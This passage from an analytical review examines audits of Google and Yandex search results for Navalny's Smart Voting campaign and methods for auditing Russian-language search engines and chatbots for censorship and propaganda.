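The researchers also argue that selective removal can help misinformation and anti-Western conspiracy theories spread. This is plausible, since other results replace the ones removed. But to show that it happened here, they would have needed to know what Yandex returned before the delisting.

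### Filter bubbles

The claim about "platform-wide filter bubbles" goes further beyond the evidence. A filter bubble, in Eli Pariser's original sense, arises when a service adapts to each person and shows them more of what they already like. The researchers extend the idea to everyone who uses the same engine, so that Yandex's users would see one version of Smart Voting and Google's users another. They say only that this "may" happen.

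The audit recorded the results each engine showed to a browser that clicked on none of them, but not how many people searched for the phrase, what they opened or what else they read. Around half of the links on each engine were neutral, and a voter could also have heard about the campaign on YouTube or Telegram. Some people use both engines, but market-share figures do not measure how many.

People also choose their search engine, sometimes because of its results, as in Zhdanov's advice to switch to Google. Williams and Carley (2025), in *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines*, studied a more extreme example on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where users compare engines by how readily they return racist or conspiratorial material. In 1,218 comments comparing at least three engines, users rated Yandex best 322 times and Google 139 times. These users are not typical, but they show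 that people's opinions can determine which engine they use, as well as the reverse. So a difference between Google's users and Yandex's users would not prove that the search results had caused it.

### Whether Google should comply

Makhortykh and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether Google should collaborate with authoritarian states, as it increasingly seemed to be doing in Russia, or refuse, as it did with Smart Voting. Refusing would risk fines and perhaps withdrawal from the market, as in China.

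The argument for Google staying in Russia is that it is still useful when it partly complies. Russian users could find the Smart Voting website through Google on the last day of voting, and many of them would have had only Yandex if Google had left. The argument against staying is that the authorities learn from each concession which threats work. Google complied only in part, keeping the links in search but removing the app within hours once its staff were in danger.

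It is also unclear whether the refusal was a matter of principle, since the injunction was hard to carry out anyway. A clearer order, backed by the threats that got the app removed, might have been obeyed.

Google's usual policy of favouring established media could help the Russian state even if Google received no order to do so. The researchers wondered what would happen if independent Russian outlets continued to disappear, since Google would then have to rank state media higher or change its rules for countries without a free press. Erhardt and Khanna found that Google's preference for news led it to show users about twice as much Russian state media as Yandex did, which suggests that the problem already existed.

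### Yandex's owners and its share of searches

Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars also ask whether there is a point at which Yandex should count as a Kremlin information asset, like the state broadcaster RT. The comparison was weak in 2021, because RT makes programmes with state money, whereas Yandex was a commercial company that had private shareholders and made its money from advertising and other services.

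Yandex was not fully independent of the state either. Meduza's *Toxic assets* (2022) reports that officials began visiting the company in 2008, when they asked it to show only articles from Kremlin-approved sources on its homepage. According to *The Sad Fate of Yandex* (Kravets-Meinke, 2024), the state-owned bank Sberbank later paid one euro for a "golden share" that carried control over strategic decisions. In 2019 the share passed to a foundation through which the government could intervene in transactions and temporarily replace the management. Yandex also had a reason to stay on good terms with the authorities, who had taken its side in an antitrust case against Google.

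The war brought Yandex closer to the state. In 2022 it sold its news service and Zen to VK, a state-controlled company. In February 2024 its Dutch parent announced the sale of the Russian business, including search, for 475 billion roubles ($5.2 billion), about a sixth of what Yandex's shares had been worth before the invasion. Kravets-Meinke describes the buyers as investors with close ties to the Kremlin, while bne IntelliNews' *Yandex captures 70% of Russia's search market, outpacing Google* (2026) describes a consortium led by local managers and selected oligarchs.

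The case for treating Yandex as a Kremlin asset is thus much stronger now than when the researchers suggested it. But the sale of Yandex came too late to explain the 2021 results, and it may not have changed much. In a January 2024 audit, just before the sale, Makhortykh found a high proportion of propaganda-supporting results on Yandex, according to notes on his conference talk in Bruns (2026), *Search Results Supporting Russian Propaganda on Russian and Western Search Engines*.

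More people now see Yandex's results. The researchers described the Russian market as roughly split between the two engines, using figures from the web analytics firm StatCounter. In April 2026 Yandex's head of search, Dmitry Masyuk, put its share at around 70% and Google's at 30%, bne IntelliNews reported. Part of that rise comes from the change of measure, since Yandex already had about 60% in 2022 by its own count. Kravets-Meinke gave a figure of about 70% in May 2024.

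Yandex credits its lead to better search on particular themes and to its Alice AI technology. It may also have benefited from Roskomnadzor's block on Google News in March 2022 and, more recently, from the loss of security certificates by some Russian websites, including those of banks. Kommersant's *Серфинг приводят в соответствие* (2026) cites the lost certificates as the reason users are moving from foreign browsers to Yandex. The monthly audience of Yandex's search app was 31% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier.

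## Lessons for auditing search engines and chatbots in Russian

The Smart Voting audit could only detect censorship that affected searches for one phrase, in Russian, from a browser that seemed to be in Saint Petersburg. Later audits of search engines and chatbots used other queries, locations and languages, and their findings depended heavily on those choices.

### The choice of query

Makhortykh and colleagues left out related searches such as "SmartVote app" and "Smart Voting Navalny" because the trademark injunction did not cover them. In the appendix, they assume that neither engine censored these searches, since nobody had explicitly asked the engines to, but they recommend checking. The assumption is reasonable for the injunction but doubtful for the registry of banned sites, which applied regardless of what the user typed. People who searched Yandex for Navalny's name probably didn't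 find the campaign's website either.

A very general query can miss censorship altogether. At a conference in September 2025, Urman presented a study of the images Google and Yandex returned for "war Ukraine" in English, Russian and German in March 2021, June 2022 and January 2023. The 2021 results provided a baseline from before the full-scale invasion. The Smart Voting audit had no comparable baseline. Bruns (2025) reports in *How Search Engines Represent the Russian War on Ukraine* that the two engines differed only a little. Both mostly showed armed men and tanks. Yandex showed more ruins from 2022 on, and Ukrainians were especially prominent in its results.

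The query may have been too general to trigger censorship. This would fit Yandex's leaked code, whose rules about pictures of Putin applied to particular insults, and the BBC's much more one-sided results for "Bucha". There are at least two other explanations. The searches came from a server in Frankfurt, where Yandex does not have to apply Russian delisting. And the coding recorded details such as location, gender and whether people were soldiers or civilians, so a picture of a ruined block of flats would count the same whether the page it came from blamed Russia or Ukraine. The study is therefore weak evidence that Yandex treats the war even-handedly.

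Candidates' names are an obvious alternative for election audits. In *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025) searched for all 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal election three weeks and one week before the vote. They collected over 1.2 million text results, compared with 731 links in the Smart Voting audit. A similar audit in Russia in 2021 could have compared results for the 225 candidates Team Navalny recommended with those for their United Russia opponents. Since the list came out only two days before voting, the researchers would have had to search for every candidate beforehand to get a baseline. But a single disputed page could not have changed the findings by ten percentage points, as it could in the Smart Voting audit.

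The Swiss audit also took account of where a link appeared on the page. Rohrbach and colleagues gave each link a weight of 1 divided by its rank, so the first link counted 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. A source type's prominence is then:

prominence = (sum of 1/rank for links of that type) / (sum of 1/rank for all links)

If each link on a page of ten is weighted by one divided by its rank, the first link has 34% of the total weight and the tenth has 3.4%. In the Smart Voting audit's plain shares, both count as 10%. If Google put the Smart Voting website first, the site's plain share understates how visible it was. Plain shares also don't show whether users saw Yandex's many blogs at the top of the page or had to scroll down to them.

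### Location and browser

A VPN server is not always in the country its provider advertises. Makhortykh and colleagues checked locations with lookup services, which rely on the IP address, as search engines largely do, so the check was probably good enough for this purpose. It could not show whether Google or Yandex recognised the address as a VPN's and treated it differently from a home connection.

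Agents in Frankfurt can record how Yandex ranks pages but may not detect which pages it has delisted for users in Russia. The best design would send the same query from Russia and from abroad at the same time, as the BBC did by hand in 2022, but nobody did this for Smart Voting.

All the Smart Voting searches used Firefox, although earlier audits had found that some results differ between browsers. Running the same searches in Chrome would have tested whether the browser affected the results, with little extra effort. Yandex's own browser would also be worth adding, since more people in Russia are moving to it.

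### The language of the query

Few audits compare languages, and even fewer of them include non-Western ones. In one exception, *Algorithmically Curated Lies*, Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) tested how Google, Bing and Yandex handled the false story that the United States funded laboratories in Ukraine to develop biological weapons. The Kremlin used this story to justify its invasion. In June 2022, their agents searched for "ukraine biolabs" in English, German, Russian and Ukrainian from Paris, Frankfurt and Zurich, in four rounds over two days. Each engine had 28 agents, so a link that one agent saw by chance had little effect on the totals.

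Counting every result that repeated the story without debunking it, the shares were 33% on Google, 44% on Bing and 70% on Yandex. These totals hide a large difference between languages. The table gives the narrower share of results that actively promoted the story:

| Language of the query | Google | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19.9% | 71.1% |
| German | 10.0% | 53.2% |
| Russian | 63.8% | 57.2% |

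Google did far better than Yandex in English and German but slightly worse in Russian. On Google, the English query returned about four results debunking the story for every one promoting it, while the Russian query returned more than two promoting it for every one debunking it. The odds of getting a promoting rather than a debunking result were about nine times as high in Russian as in English. Anyone auditing Google only in English would have badly overestimated how well it protects Russian speakers.

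Kuznetsova and colleagues attribute this to all three engines' preference for news outlets. In English and German, this preference often reduces misinformation, but many of the biggest Russian-language outlets belong to the state or follow its line. Kremlin-sponsored sources supplied 42.9% of Google's results in Russian and only 1.5% in Ukrainian. The Smart Voting researchers had feared that Google's usual policy would lead to something similar in Russia. Yandex's share of such sources in Russian was still much higher, at 89.5%.

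News was only part of Google's problem. Its results promoting the claims about the supposed laboratories came most often from a Chinese website called Russian News and from the State Duma's website. Others were petitions on the Ukrainian president's official site that called the laboratories "factories of death", which trolls may have written. A search engine that treats a government domain as reliable can promote whatever the public posts there.

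The earlier conspiracy-theory audit used only English queries. If Yandex's results are worse in English than in Russian, as they were in the Smart Voting audit, the earlier audit probably exaggerates how unreliable Yandex is for Russian users. But 57.2% is still a very high share, and the Smart Voting comparison is based on a single query.

The Ukrainian results on Yandex show how much can change in two days. On the first morning, about 55% of them promoted the story in all three cities. By the second evening the share was 12.5% in Zurich, 4.7% in Frankfurt and zero in Paris. Researchers who had searched only once could have reported either extreme. (Google's share in Ukrainian was 22.2% over the whole period.)

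Location seemed to matter much less than language. Searching from Germany instead of Switzerland raised the odds of a result promoting Smart Voting by 11%, while searching in Russian instead of English roughly tripled them across the three engines. But all the agents were in Western Europe and used the .com versions of the engines, so their Russian results show what a Russian speaker abroad would see. People in Russia may see something quite different.

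### Recruiting people in Russia

Makhortykh and colleagues suggest getting around the limits of VPNs by recruiting paid online workers in the country under study, who could search manually or run the software on their own computers. These workers could also choose their own search terms. An audit with a fixed query doesn't show whether voters would have typed "Smart Voting", the name of the app or a question about their local candidates, each of which might have led to different results.

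Such help from volunteers has become riskier since the researchers proposed it. Since September 2025, Russian law has allowed fines of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles for deliberately searching for and accessing material that the state has listed as extremist, including through a VPN. The law did not make using a VPN an offence in itself. It covers specific material, so searching for the name of a campaign may well be legal even though a court has declared the organisation behind it extremist. But a volunteer can't rely on the police to make that distinction, especially if a script on their computer has searched for the name four times a day for two weeks. A search history can also draw the authorities' attention to someone for other reasons, which may be a greater worry than the fine.

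The 2021 study needed no ethics review because it collected no data from human users, but a study that recruited people would need one. A reasonable compromise would be to use software with a Russian IP address for sensitive searches and ask volunteers to run only harmless ones, such as the weather or a football result. If the software and the volunteers got similar results for the harmless searches, researchers could have more confidence in the software's political results. This wouldn't rule out special treatment of political queries from home connections, but it would avoid putting volunteers at risk.

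### Refusals by chatbots

Auditors can count a chatbot's refusals to answer more easily than links missing from search results, because a search engine that hides a link still returns a full page. Establishing the cause is equally hard in both cases.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models, including YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat, to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. If a model gave exactly the same refusal about many different people, they classed it as preset, assuming that a filter had replaced the model's answer with a prepared text. They classed other refusals as generated, and these probably came from the model's own training. GigaChat refused 33.5% of questions in Russian and 7.5% in English.

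| | All refusals | Preset | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GigaChat, in Russian** | 33.5% | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| **YandexGPT, in Russian** | 27.0% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| **YandexGPT, in Spanish** | 26.1% | 21.2% | 4.9% |

The researchers suggest that the Russian companies tailor their restrictions to a domestic audience. GigaChat's figures fit this well, but YandexGPT's fit less well because it refused almost as often in Spanish as in Russian. Most of YandexGPT's Russian refusals were also generated refusals, a category that includes answers stating that the model has no information about the person. Some of these may reflect a real lack of information, though YandexGPT presumably has more information in Russian than in other languages.

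Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions, meaning facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned and one left out. For Russian-born figures whom the models widely accused of crimes, YandexGPT's English answers omitted such an accusation in one case out of 47, while GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, did so in 11. Omissions have to be read together with refusals, because a model can't omit anything from an answer it refuses to give. If YandexGPT refuses the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers will look unusually complete, so its lower count doesn't show that it withholds less than GPT-4o.

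Western chatbots can also withhold political information in Russian. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, compared ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later Gemini) on political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine returned the information. Its behaviour generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaked Yandex data, came from the Russian authorities. This match is not evidence that Google followed the guidelines, since it might have restricted the same topics for its own reasons, such as concern about political errors. The effect on users would be the same in either case. Google had kept linking to a state-banned website in September 2021, but its chatbot later withheld information without a court order to do so.

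Urman and Makhortykh could tell whether Bard avoided Putin in particular or politicians in general because they also asked about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the regime, such as Navalny, which an audit that recorded only refusals would have missed.

The newest evidence on Yandex's chatbot, Alice, comes from much smaller tests. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes a study by his project, Policy Genome, which asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In Russian, Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven answers (86%) and never refused to answer. In English, it refused six of the seven questions. The difference is hard to attribute to chance, but the exact percentages mean little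 because each answer counts for 14 percentage points.

Samokhodskyi also filmed Alice writing a truthful answer in English about the Bucha massacre and then replacing it with a refusal. The video is good evidence of a filter that checks answers after the model has written them. Software that saves only the finished answer would have recorded an ordinary refusal, so future audits of chatbots should record the text as it appears. Samokhodskyi calls the replacement deliberate censorship, but *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* says the study did not aim to prove intent. The video alone can't show whether the filter targeted true statements or any statement about Bucha.

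A later test in English found Alice more forthcoming. In July 2026 Russia Matters, a Harvard-based project, put nine questions about the war to five chatbots for *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). Alice declined three, each time with the same sentence about topics on which it might be mistaken. It answered the other six, and called the conflict a war even though the Russian government's term is "special military operation". One refusal came in Russian, and when the testers asked for English, Alice named Russia as the country that started the war. A filter that depends on the language of the answer could explain this, but so could chance. *Stochastic lies*, an audit of three chatbots on Russian disinformation, found that chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Neither test of Alice is a substitute for repeating every question many times.

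Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, gave one reason for its chatbot's refusals when he said that if it answered badly, "we would most likely be banned altogether", according to Respublica's *Censored AI*, a strongly anti-Kremlin article. But the refusals also angered officials such as former president Dmitry Medvedev, who attacked the company because the chatbot would not answer questions about Ukraine. One of those questions was only about the date of an American law on seizing Russian assets, according to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*.

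This pressure could push Yandex from refusing to answer towards giving propaganda. The Ghent researchers found many refusals in Russian from a 2024 version of YandexGPT, while Samokhodskyi found none from Alice in January 2026. The questions were too different to establish a change, since most of the 2,371 biographies had nothing to do with the war. Anyone tracking only the refusal rate would mistake a shift from refusals to propaganda for greater openness.

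Where people live also determines which chatbots they can use. Nilsson-Julien (2026) notes in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that sanctions and other restrictions limit access to Western models in Russia. Samokhodskyi argues that in countries such as Belarus, these restrictions leave the market to Yandex and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Audits of ChatGPT in Russian are therefore most relevant to Russian speakers abroad, some of whom also use Yandex.

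### The 2026 State Duma election

Russians elected a new State Duma in September 2026, when the state had blocked most independent media. The materials for repeating the Smart Voting audit are publicly available in the Harvard Dataverse, but running the same search again would not by itself show whether the engines had changed. Google and Yandex could return more state media than in 2021 because independent newsrooms had closed or lost their readers in Russia. Researchers could check this by searching, both from Russia and from abroad, for the exact headlines of independent articles about the election. If an engine finds an article abroad but not in Russia, delisting is the likely cause. If it finds the article in both places but leaves it off the first page for ordinary election queries, the ranking must be the cause.
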